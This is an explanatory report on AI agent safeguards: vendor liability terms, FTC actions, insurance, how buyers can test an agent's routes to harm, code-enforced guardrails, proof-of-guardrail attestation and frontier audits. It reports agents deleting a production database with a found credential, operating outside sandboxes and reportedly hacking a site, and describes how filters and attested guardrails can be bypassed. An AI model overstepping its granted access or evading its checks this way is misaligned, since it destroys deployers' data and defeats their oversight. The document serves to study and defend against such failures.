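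Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. In the closest study, *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025), 520 online participants imagined inheriting €100,000 and decided how much of it to let an advisor invest. Some had a human advisor. The rest had the same automated advisor with no assurance, with a certificate from the German testing organization TÜV, or with a mathematical proof that it worked correctly.

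The assurances made little difference. People gave the automated advisor an average of €51,673 with no assurance, €54,454 with the certificate and €56,020 with the proof. These differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.538), and trust in the advisor didn't rise either. This is some evidence against the licensing effect, since people didn't hand over significantly more money when the advisor had a respected certificate.

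It isn't strong evidence, though. People's answers varied so widely that the study can't rule out an increase of around €10,000 from either assurance. Tausch and colleagues also told participants in the certificate group that certification did not ensure the advisor functioned correctly. An advertisement would be unlikely to display that warning so prominently. The participants were also members of the public using imaginary money. A security reviewer has more expertise but may also have a manager waiting for approval, which could make a vendor's claim more useful as a justification.

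Other studies have parts of the design needed. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) used short scenarios to learn how 205 users decide what data an agent may see or share, so the basic method is practical. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students who had tried an agent called OpenClaw rated themselves as highly willing to use such a tool in future if it had safeguards. There is no matching rating for the same tool without safeguards, so nobody can tell how much of that willingness was due to the safeguards.

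An experiment with reviewers would show whether claims persuade them to grant more access, but not whether that access leads to more incidents. To test the second question, researchers would need to record each organization's confidence and its agents' permissions before any incidents occurred, then count incidents the same way everywhere and divide by the number of agents. Teleport could take an easier first step with the answers it already has, by publishing incident rates for confident and less confident organizations separately within each level of access. If the 39-point gap nearly disappeared among organizations that gave their AI systems similar access, wider access would become a more likely reason for it, but if the gap stayed the same, access could hardly be the reason.

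## Who bears the loss when an advertised safeguard does not hold

When an agent gets past a safeguard, the company that deployed the agent usually pays for most of the damage. Who pays depends more on the contract with the vendor than on the vendor's advertising, though a buyer may well have read only the advertising.

### What a standard contract promises

Vendors mostly sell agents on the terms they already used for other online software. *Agentic AI* (2026), a briefing for businesses by the law firm Clifford Chance, sets out the usual terms. The vendor supplies the product "as is", without promising that it is accurate, reliable or fit for the customer's purpose. It won't pay for lost profits, lost data or indirect losses, and it caps its total liability at the fees. Clifford Chance gives a coding agent that deletes a database as an example of a loss these terms generally exclude. Barry,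 in *AI Terms of Service Hope You Don't Read the Fine Print*, found the same pattern at OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic, with a typical cap of 12 months' fees.

Anysphere, the company behind Cursor (which it now calls Grok Build), makes business customers only one promise about how well the product works. Under its *Master Services Agreement*, the product must perform "substantially in accordance with the Documentation", meaning the manuals, guides and technical documentation. Anysphere disclaims every other warranty, including any that the service will be secure or achieve an intended result.

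A safeguard that Cursor advertises therefore has some contractual backing only if its documentation also describes it. This is a problem for buyers because Cursor made its stronger claims in its announcements. It advertised Auto-review as "safer execution", but in its documentation it describes the run modes as "best-effort guardrails". If the classifier lets a destructive command through, Anysphere can reply that the product worked as documented. A customer would have a better claim if the documentation stated that a command needed approval and Cursor ran it without asking.

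The agreement also replaces all earlier "agreements, understandings, and representations, whether written or oral". Vendors use this kind of term, called an entire-agreement clause, to stop customers from relying on what a salesperson told them or what they read on a web page before signing.

Another clause covers features that run code without a person's review. Customers who enable one accept all the risks, including data loss, and are responsible for "ensuring appropriate safeguards, testing, and monitoring are in place". A customer who used Auto-review because Cursor presented it as the default might argue that it never enabled the feature. By June 2025, ten months before the PocketOS deletion, Anysphere had already made users responsible for the risks of its models' suggestions, according to *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* (Schneider, 2025).

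Other agent vendors divide the work similarly. The *Enterprise Terms of Service* from Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, leave customers to judge whether the output suits their purpose and where a person should review it.

Vendors rarely cover claims by outsiders either. Anysphere agrees to defend customers against claims that its product infringes intellectual property, but makes no similar commitment for harm that an agent does to a customer's own clients. A company that had to honor its agent's mistaken promise, as Air Canada did, would normally pay for it alone.

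### What a customer recovers from a $500,000 loss

Suppose a company pays $24,000 a year for an agent on Anysphere's business terms. The agent gets past an advertised safeguard and deletes the production database, which costs the company $500,000: $300,000 in lost profits, $140,000 for the lost data, and $60,000 for temporary staff who serve customers by hand until the system works again.

| Situation | Most the customer could recover | Reason |
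|---|---|---|
| The vendor broke a promise and the contract has no limits | $500,000 | The whole loss counts |
| The safeguard appeared only in an advertisement | $0 | The vendor broke no promise in the contract |
| The documentation promised the safeguard, and only the exclusion applies | $60,000 | Lost data and profits don't count |
| The documentation promised the safeguard, and the cap applies too | $24,000 | The cap is 12 months' fees |
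| The customer had enabled automatic execution | $0 | The customer accepted the risk |
| The vendor was grossly negligent | $60,000 | The cap no longer applies, but the exclusion does |

On these terms, a customer with a good claim recovers less than 5% of its loss. Even the $24,000 is uncertain, because the vendor could argue that the cost of temporary staff was an indirect loss. The customer would also have to sue in Texas, without a jury and without joining other customers in a class action, and could easily spend more on the lawsuit than it recovered.

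The row on gross negligence (carelessness far worse than an ordinary mistake) follows the wording of the contract, but a court might allow more than the contract does. Jason Barnwell, chief legal officer of the contract software company Agiloft, told Barry that vendors can't escape liability for gross negligence or fraud in America or Europe. Anysphere's liability limits apply only as far as the law permits.

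Small customers who sign up online get less protection. Anysphere's *Terms of Service* contain no promise that the product will match its documentation, and they cap liability at the amount paid in the previous six months or $100, whichever is greater. For the company in the example, the cap would be $12,000 if it paid monthly. If it had paid for the whole year seven months before the deletion, the cap could be $100 on a literal reading.

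### When an advertisement can still bind the vendor

A false statement of fact that persuades someone to enter a contract is a misrepresentation, and it can have legal consequences even if the contract doesn't repeat it. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), explained the basic American rule in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), when he was a commissioner. He wrote that a customer who signed because of a material misrepresentation may either keep the contract or cancel it and get back what it paid.

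Canceling the contract would get the company in the example only its $24,000 in fees, the same amount as under the cap, and wouldn't restore its database. To recover the $500,000, the company would generally have to sue for fraud and prove that the vendor knew the claim was false or didn't care whether it was true. Some courts also award damages for careless misstatements, but they are more likely to enforce a vendor's liability limits in those cases.

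An entire-agreement clause doesn't necessarily block a fraud claim. Texas law governs Anysphere's contracts, and in *Italian Cowboy Partners v. Prudential* (2011) the Texas Supreme Court held that a standard clause doesn't block such a claim unless the customer also clearly gave up the right to say that it relied on earlier statements. Anysphere's clause doesn't include that waiver. But the customer's reliance must also have been reasonable, and a court may doubt that it was if the vendor's documentation contradicted the advertisement.

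The statement must also be a factual claim rather than sales talk, which lawyers call puffery. A useful test is whether anyone could check it. "Safe and trusted guardrails" is probably puffery. "Safer execution" is closer to a factual claim, but a vendor could ask, "Safer than what?" Anthropic's statement that in auto mode "anything destructive or suspicious gets blocked" is much more specific, and the company's own study contradicts it. Railway's promise of 48 hours to undo a volume deletion was also specific, but it was true only for deletions made through the dashboard, not the API.

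No court appears to have ruled on any of these statements. A judge would consider the context, which would help Anthropic because its announcement of auto mode warned that the classifier could miss risky actions.

The customer would also have to prove that the vendor's claim influenced its decision to grant the agent access. An approval form that cited the vendor's guardrail page as the reason would help. But the same form might show that the customer had not tested the guardrail, and the vendor's lawyers would surely point that out.

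### Safety claims that the FTC has challenged

The FTC can act against deceptive advertising without proving that a vendor broke a contract. It expects companies to have evidence for their claims, and it has brought cases in which the misled customers were institutions. Customers can't sue under the FTC Act, though state laws may let them bring similar claims.

The closest parallel to an agent safeguard is the AI-powered weapons scanner that Evolv sold to schools, stadiums and hospitals. More than 800 schools in 40 states had them. In November 2024 the FTC accused the company of falsely advertising that its scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labor costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. According to the complaint, a scanner missed a seven-inch knife in October 2022 that someone then used to stab a student. School officials then made the scanners more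 sensitive, which led to a 50% false alarm rate.

Evolv had also advertised an outside test as "third party validation" by a fully independent body. The FTC alleged that Evolv helped design the test and worked with the testers to remove negative results from the report. A buyer who looked for independent evidence would have found this report.

Evolv settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The settlement banned the company from making misleading claims about its products and let certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023, but it didn't refund any past payments. Ferguson explained that the FTC had brought the case under a power that has allowed only orders about future conduct since a 2021 Supreme Court ruling.

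Many customers weren't deterred. Government Technology reported that Baltimore's public schools signed a four-year, $5.46 million contract in 2024 while the FTC was investigating. They signed too late to qualify for the right to cancel. NYU Tandon's *Schools stick with Evolv after FTC action* describes schools and other venues as still loyal and highly satisfied, though it summarizes reporting by Hunterbrook, whose affiliated fund had disclosed a stake in Evolv. Customers may have found the scanners useful despite the exaggerated claims, or may not have wanted to admit to parents that they had bought the wrong product.

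In the accessiBe case, customers had paid for protection from a legal risk. The company sold a plug-in that it said could make any website comply with the main technical guidelines on access for people with disabilities. The law firm Fredrikson quotes an advertisement promising compliance "in 48 hours for only $490 per year". In January 2025, the FTC alleged that the plug-in didn't make all customers' sites compliant and that accessiBe had presented paid reviews as independent opinions. The FTC later approved a final order that requires accessiBe to pay $1 million and forbids misleading claims.

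The FTC may use the $1 million for refunds, which would cover about 2,040 yearly subscriptions at the advertised price. Refunds would not cover what customers lost by relying on the plug-in. According to Fredrikson, scores of companies that used accessiBe were sued over inaccessible websites. A company that gave an agent production access because of a misleading guardrail claim could similarly recover its subscription fee but still face demands for compensation from its own customers.

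The FTC has kept bringing such cases under Ferguson. In August, the FTC (2026) finalized orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 over false claims about an AI-powered marketing service.

### The inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC is now examining Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models many agents use. On October 14, 2026, it sent them demands of more than 50 pages each for documents about safety incidents, safeguarding practices, marketing and privacy policies, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). An FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency was looking for possible violations of consumer protection law (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). On October 26, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic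 execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reported that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

The FTC has asked for both marketing materials and records of safeguards, so it can compare what the companies advertised with what they knew. That comparison could matter to business customers, especially if the FTC publishes its findings. But these demands are only a way to gather evidence, and the FTC hasn't publicly accused either company of deceiving anyone about an agent's safeguards.

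The inquiry also seems to be mostly about the companies' own incidents. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, it reportedly focuses on agents' safety controls, handling of consumer data, and cases in which agents operated outside their sandboxes. In one such case, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Nothing public indicates that the FTC is looking at deployments like PocketOS's or has sent demands to Cursor or Railway, although it plans to contact more companies. If it finds deception, a company that lost $500,000 should expect something like the orders against Evolv and accessiBe, neither of which compensated customers for damage from relying on the claim.

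Ferguson's view of agents may also trouble deployers. Zweifel-Keegan reports that he compares agents to tools and opposes language that makes them sound like independent actors, because companies could use it to avoid blame. By that reasoning, a shop whose agent cheats customers can't blame the agent, even if the shop was misled about the agent's safeguards.

### Whether a customer has sued

No customer appears to have publicly sued an agent vendor because an advertised safeguard failed. In the nearest case, a Californian business owner accused OpenAI of misrepresenting ChatGPT's ability to give reliable business and legal advice, according to Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* (2026). A ruling that such a claim is specific enough to be misleading could help a customer with a complaint about guardrails, but the business owner hadn't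 given an agent access to anything. The state attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October also allege misleading safety claims, but on behalf of people who used its chatbot.

Customers may have complaints despite the lack of lawsuits. A customer who can expect $24,000 at most has little reason to pay a lawyer, and a large customer may get a private settlement or a discount. Some losses also shrink, as PocketOS's did when Railway recovered the data. Courts haven't yet tested the vendors' terms against specific facts, as Barry notes, so nobody knows how far they would enforce them. Mark Khater, who heads a strategy center at the University of Cambridge, told him that the eventual cases will depend on what the provider knew about its system's limitations, and when. A vendor whose own tests had contradicted its advertising would have to explain the discrepancy.

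### European product liability

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that come onto the market on or after December 9, 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Manufacturers can't use a contract to exclude this liability. Courts have to consider how the manufacturer presented the product when they decide what safety people could expect, so an advertised safeguard might help an injured person win their case.

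But the directive gives rights only to individuals. It covers injury, property damage, and the loss or corruption of data, but excludes data used for professional purposes and property used exclusively for them. The company whose production database was deleted couldn't use the directive to recover any of its $500,000 and would have to rely on its contract and national law.

The directive could even add to a company's costs. Suppose the database held families' private pictures for a photo storage service. The families could claim for the lost pictures. Because the storage service is itself software, they could potentially claim against the company that runs it as well as the agent's vendor. The company might then recover some of the payment from the vendor, depending on national law.

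### Insurance

Some insurers have started to exclude AI risks from some policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies in January 2026. These policies cover claims by outsiders, so the exclusions matter most for agents that deal with the public. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks. One of them, W. R. Berkley, proposed an exclusion that would apply to any actual or alleged use of AI.

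A company's own lost data more often falls under cyber insurance. Some cyber policies pay only after an attack or a security failure, and an agent deleting a database with a valid credential may not count as either. A company can ask its insurer about this case before giving an agent access.

Khater expects insurers to change vendors' contracts faster than regulators will. He predicts that insurers will want evidence that a vendor shares the risk before they cover a customer's AI losses, and that customers of vendors that refuse to share it won't be able to get adequate cover. The early exclusions suggest that insurers could instead decline to cover these losses.

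### Who could have prevented the loss

Vendors argue that customers can best limit the damage because they set the agent's permissions and decide whether to keep backups. In discussing work that vendors produce with AI, Morgan Lewis' *AI Deliverables and Liability* describes the objection that a vendor paying for every loss would be insuring decisions it couldn't control.

If each year one customer in 100 lost $500,000, full compensation would cost the vendor an average of $5,000 per customer, about a fifth of the $24,000 fee. At one in 20, it would cost $25,000, more than the whole fee. Full compensation might also give customers less reason to take precautions, such as limiting what a credential can access or paying for a second backup.

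Customers reply that the vendor sold the safeguard as the reason not to worry. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, said in a statement quoted by PC Gamer that his setup was "exactly what these vendors tell developers to do". In *Moving from Generative AI to AI Agents* (2026), Faegre Drinker asks how customers can rely on agents whose developers won't stand behind their performance. The savings come from letting the agent work unsupervised, so customers lose much of what they paid for if the contract assumes a person will check everything. Faegre Drinker compares agents to outsourcing, in which a contractor takes responsibility for its workers. Standard software contracts, by contrast, usually promise only that the service will be available.

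Each side's argument holds for some failures. If a vendor clearly describes the limits of its safeguards and a customer then connects a billing system that none of them covers, the customer should bear the loss, because only the customer could have known about the connection. The vendor should bear much more of the loss when its approval prompt fails to appear as documented, or when it advertises protection for a route that its safeguard doesn't cover, because the customer can't inspect the vendor's software and had reason to believe the description. Morgan Lewis recommends a similar principle, that whoever can best understand and control a risk should bear it. At PocketOS, who should bear the loss would depend partly on the approval settings, which remain unknown.

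Current contracts don't make this distinction. In the example, the vendor pays at most $24,000 even if its own software malfunctioned, unless the customer proves something as serious as gross negligence. A cap that low gives the vendor little financial reason to describe its safeguards accurately, apart from its reputation and the small chance of an FTC case.

A customer with enough bargaining power can change this. Under Anysphere's business agreement, the order form takes precedence over the standard terms if they conflict. The customer could ask the vendor to write the advertised claim into that form, for example that the agent can't delete a volume without a named person's approval, and to accept a higher liability cap for breaching it. If the vendor refuses, the customer learns before granting any access that the vendor won't commit to the claim on those terms. Lander & Rogers' *Agentic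 AI contracts*, a law firm's response to the PocketOS deletion, predicts that vendors won't accept blanket liability for what an agent does but may accept it for specific duties, such as regular testing or keeping recent backups.

Smaller customers often have to take the standard terms or go without. Clifford Chance thinks negotiation may be impossible for off-the-shelf tools, and advises companies with weak contractual protection to consider whether they want agents making high-stakes decisions at all. If they use agents, it suggests configuring them so they can't reach sensitive systems or take irreversible actions.

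## What evidence would justify the access

A standard contract returns little of a large loss, so a buyer needs its evidence before it grants access. A buyer can produce most of that evidence itself by turning the vendor's claim into a test:

1. List the outcomes the company can't accept, in terms that someone could check afterward.
2. List every route by which the agent could cause each one. Routes include built-in tools, tools the company connects, terminal (or "shell") commands, and credentials stored where the agent can read them.
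3. Mark which safeguard acts on each route, and whether it is an enforced control.
4. Try each route in a copy of the real environment.
5. Grant only the permissions for which a tested control covers every route to harm.

In the fourth step, an engineer should use the agent's credential to attempt the harmful action directly. Asking the agent to do it is a weaker test, because an agent that refuses today may comply next week.

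### An agent that may restart servers

Suppose an online shop wants an agent to restart servers that freeze overnight. The agent must not delete data. The vendor advertises guardrails against destructive actions, and its documentation describes a filter that reads terminal commands. The shop's engineers first decide what "delete data" means. They settle on any permanent loss of orders, invoices or backups, including loss by overwriting. Then they build a copy of the system and try each route, with these invented results:

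| Route | How the agent could destroy data | Does the vendor's filter act? | Result in the copy | What the shop does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in restart tool | It can restart any server, including one that keeps new orders on a temporary disk | No | The orders vanished | Limits the tool to 12 web servers that store nothing |
| Connected tool from the hosting company | It includes a function for deleting disks | No | The tool deleted a disk | Issues a credential that can only restart those 12 servers |
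| Connected monitoring tool | It can run a clean-up script when a disk fills | No | The script deleted old invoices | Makes the connection read-only |
| Terminal commands | A command can erase files or empty a database table | Yes | The filter missed 3 of 50 destructive commands | Removes terminal access |
| Stored credential | A forgotten script contains the key to the backup account | No | The key deleted the backups | Cancels the key and moves the agent to a machine that holds no others |

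After making these changes, the engineers repeat every attempt, and each one fails. They also check that the agent can still do its job. At least one test should make a destructive action the quickest fix, as deleting files would be for a full disk. PocketOS's agent deleted the database while trying to fix a different problem.

The advertised filter covered one route out of five, and the shop has now closed that route, so the filter adds no protection against deletion. The case for access depends entirely on the narrow credential, the limited tools and the separate machine.

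The list of routes will probably be incomplete. A credential that permits only restarts also blocks actions that nobody thought to list, whereas a filter for known dangerous commands can miss them. Neither helps if the agent finds a second credential, so the shop should search the agent's machine for keys and keep a backup that no credential on that machine can reach. In the expected-loss formula, the backup reduces the damage from each failure.

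The test copy has to match the real system's permissions and leftover files but stay cut off from production. PocketOS's agent was also working in a test environment, but it could read a token for the live account.

Some hosting companies don't offer a restart-only credential. Railway's narrowest token, for instance, covers everything in one environment. In that case, the shop could run a small program, on a machine the agent can't read, that holds the powerful credential and accepts only requests to restart one of the 12 servers. The engineers would test that program by trying to make it do anything else.

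A single refused attempt is good evidence that a permission check works, at least until someone changes the settings. A filter built on a language model needs many more tests. To be 95% confident that the filter misses fewer than one destructive command in 1,000, a business would need to run about 3,000 varied tests without a miss.

An agent that can't delete anything could still restart all 12 servers at once and take the shop offline, so the shop might also limit it to one restart every ten minutes. Sure uses a production restart as an example of an action that a system should hold until it has checked how much of the business the restart would affect. He also recommends replaying a request after changing the circumstances. The engineers could take one server off the approved list, repeat a restart request that had worked for it, and confirm that the system now refuses. If the restart went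 ahead, the control would have failed, even if the system logged it.

### Which rules ordinary code can enforce

The shop's rule was easy to enforce because "restart these 12 servers and nothing else" can be written directly as code. Hong and colleagues, who call such checks symbolic guardrails, studied how often this is possible. They first reviewed 80 benchmarks, or standard tests, of agent safety and security. Of these, 61% gave the agent no safety rules at all, and another 24% gave it only vague goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe". A vendor's high score on such a test may mainly show that its agent's behavior matches the testers' idea of common sense.

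The medical benchmark, one of three in the experiments, had no safety rules, so the researchers had language models write some, partly by working through possible hazards.

| Benchmark | Rules that code could enforce | Model | Runs with a violation, without checks | Tasks completed without checks | Tasks completed with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench (airline) | 42 of 51 | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
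| τ²-Bench (airline) | 42 of 51 | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| CAR-bench (in-car assistant) | 17 of 18 | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| MedAgentBench (medical records) | 34 of 57 | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

The checks cut these violations to zero by design, and they didn't make the agents less useful. The gains on the car and medical tasks were statistically significant, but those on the airline tasks could be due to chance, since there were only 50 of them.

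Comparing the details of a request with the company's records was enough for 81% of the enforceable airline rules but only 47% of the medical ones. Five of the 93 enforceable rules needed anything more elaborate, such as tracking where a piece of information came from. But someone has to know what each rule should be, and Hong and colleagues left out ten of the medical rules because writing them required a clinician's knowledge, such as the right dosage units for each drug.

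Narrower tools also reduced violations before the researchers added any checks. In the original medical benchmark, the agent composed its own web requests, and 39% of runs contained a violation. When the researchers gave it eight specific tools instead, the rate fell to 23%, and the share of tasks completed fell from 64% to 59%. The shop made a similar change when it took away the terminal.

Code could not enforce the other 33 of the 126 rules as written. Developers can sometimes make such a rule enforceable by changing it. Hong and colleagues suggest replacing "don't offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks" with a block on the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". A program can check that, but the tool would stay blocked for a customer who writes "I want my money back". For rules like this, the buyer has to choose between a clumsy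 control and one that sometimes fails.

### The low-risk limit

The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies, which published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on May 1, 2026, would still be cautious about the shop's agent. According to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), the guidance contains more than 100 recommendations and is the first from these governments specifically about agents. The agencies rule out broad access, limit agents to low-risk tasks, and want overlapping controls so that no single failure is enough to cause harm. They also want organizations to widen an agent's access and independence in stages, and to reduce both if the agent fails.

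At the shop, the agent might only propose restarts for its first month. It could then restart one server with an employee's approval, and later restart the web servers by itself. The narrow credential, the limit on how often it may restart servers, and the separate backup would be the overlapping controls.

The agencies list system resets and the deletion of critical records as actions that a person should approve when a mistake would do serious damage. That would include resetting the server that takes payments, but probably not one of 12 interchangeable web servers. An agent that has to wake an engineer at 3 a.m. for approval saves the shop much less. The agencies also suggest considering solutions other than agents for repetitive work. An ordinary script can restart a server that stops responding, so the shop should ask whether it needs the agent at all.

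The agencies make several other recommendations that would strengthen the shop's test. They advise organizations to check regularly whether an agent can get around its filters, monitors and human approvals, to bar agents from changing their own permissions, and to hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. The recommendations are not legally binding. Mayer Brown suggests that companies weigh them against their business priorities and risk tolerance, but adds that regulators may come to expect something similar.

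Many vendors and deployers accept higher stakes than the agencies do if the controls are enforced. OpenAI's security guide describes an agent that pays invoices within a limit that the payment system checks. NHS England rated its remaining risk from autonomous agents as low once it had decided to block the connector that lets them start work unaided. Hong and colleagues argue that rules in code could let companies use specialized agents in high-stakes settings. Sure would allow actions with serious consequences if the evidence were stronger.

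The disagreement is partly about what "low-risk" describes. The agencies apply it to the task, whereas NHS England's rating describes the risk left after the controls. Restarting a bank's payment servers is a high-risk task, but if the agent can restart only one server at a time while the others keep running, the bank might reasonably call the remaining risk low.

The rest of the disagreement is about whether anyone can measure the remaining risk. The agencies write that the weaknesses of current evaluations can make reliable validation "nearly impossible". They also stress that many failures come from interactions between components that work properly alone. The vendor Anthropic also warned investors in its prospectus that errors or security flaws in autonomous products "may result in real-world consequences", as quoted by Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding'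 safety commitments*.

The agencies' argument is strong against safeguards that depend on a model's judgment but weaker against permission checks, which block a forbidden deletion however the agent words its request. Permission checks don't assess whether an allowed action is wise, though. They also work best for agents with a fixed set of tools, because nobody can list everything an agent might do with a terminal and an internet connection. Higher stakes therefore seem acceptable when code rules out the worst outcome and the buyer has tested that code. When the worst outcome is something the agent has permission to do, such as paying a large invoice to the wrong supplier, the low-risk limit is still good advice. The agencies tie their caution to current security practices and standards, so they may relax it as these mature.

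### Proof that a guardrail ran

A buyer can test its own systems but usually can't see what runs on the vendor's. If a vendor hosts an agent and claims that every response passes through a guardrail, the buyer normally has to trust that claim. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check it.

One method relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that the hardware seals off so that even the person running the machine can't secretly change the program inside. The vendor puts a guardrail whose code is public into a small program that handles everything going into and out of the agent. As the program loads, the hardware computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. The vendor then loads its own agent, which can stay private.

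When a customer sends a message *x* and the agent produces a response *r*, the guardrail program computes a fingerprint of the exchange, Hash(*x*, *r*). The hardware puts this fingerprint and one of the program's code in a statement and signs it with a key that the vendor doesn't control. The customer checks the signature, computes the same two fingerprints from the public code and the exchange, and compares them with those in the statement. If the signature is valid and both fingerprints match, the advertised guardrail program handled that exchange.

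Jin and colleagues made 210 attempts to cheat by changing the guardrail's code, the signed statement or the response, and the customer's check caught them all. On Amazon's cloud, guardrail checks and responses took 25% to 38% longer than in an ordinary setup, with a reported average of 34%. Each signed statement took another tenth of a second. The server cost $0.192 an hour, about 18 times the $0.0104 for an ordinary one that could run the same agent. Running it all month would cost roughly $140 instead of $8, which is little for a company with a production database at stake.

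A guardrail can run every time and still fail. Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails in the experiments, caught only 54% of the unsafe content, so a valid proof that it ran could accompany a harmful response. Because the guardrail's code is public, a dishonest vendor can also practice against it until something harmful gets through. If the agent can run commands inside the sealed environment, it might bypass the guardrail. In the experiments, Llama Guard also ran on an outside service, so the proof covered only the code that called the service, and the customer still had to trust the service's answer. Jin and colleagues warn vendors not to advertise the method as proof of safety.

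The proof also can't show that the filter covers every way the agent can act. The shop's vendor could prove that its filter had examined every terminal command even if the agent had deleted a disk through the hosting company's tool. The method would be more useful if the sealed program contained an enforced rule, such as the list of 12 servers, and held the only credential that could restart them. Proof that the program had handled a request would then almost prove that the rule had been followed. The shop would still have to make sure that the agent couldn't find another credential.

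### What an audit of the developer would add

Outside auditors can examine far more of a developer's work than a signed statement covers. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent experts check leading AI developers' safety and security claims using private information, such as training records and staff interviews. The paper describes four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors still depend heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out significant deception at the fourth level, but the top two levels aren't yet feasible. Some of the paper's many contributors work for organizations that assess AI companies or agents, including METR and the AI Underwriting Company, so they have a stake in the proposal.

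Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to outside audits under an accord with the White House. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each has committed to hire an auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for its safety controls by January 31, 2027. The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A buyer may therefore know who a developer's auditor is at the start of 2027 without knowing the audit's findings.

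Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also doesn't define auditors' qualifications or independence, so two developers could meet the same commitment with very different assessments. Desai's firm sells such assessments and would probably gain from stricter requirements. The warning is still sound, as is the advice to ask who did the assessment, which safeguards they examined and what they left out. Customers who don't ask may mistake a narrow report for an endorsement of the whole system, as some already do with certificates.

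Suppose the shop's agent runs on a model from one of the six companies, and a thorough auditor's report confirms that the developer runs the tests it describes, publishes the results honestly and fixes the problems it finds. That would be a good reason to believe a published block rate, but the auditor would know nothing about the shop's 12 servers, its hosting credential or the forgotten key to its backups. The accord also addresses different dangers from the one that worries the shop. Duball describes commitments to monitor models' capabilities and alignment and to prevent the models from hacking into systems, whereas the shop is worried about an agent using access the shop gave it.

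The audited company may not even be the one that sold the agent, since Salesforce and Sierra, for example, are not among the six.

Brundage and colleagues warn that even an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a developer changes its systems, and they want findings to expire automatically once their assumptions no longer hold. The shop can apply the same rule to its own approval. The form would name the model version, tools and credential that the engineers tested, and the agent would lose access if any of these changed before the engineers repeated the test.
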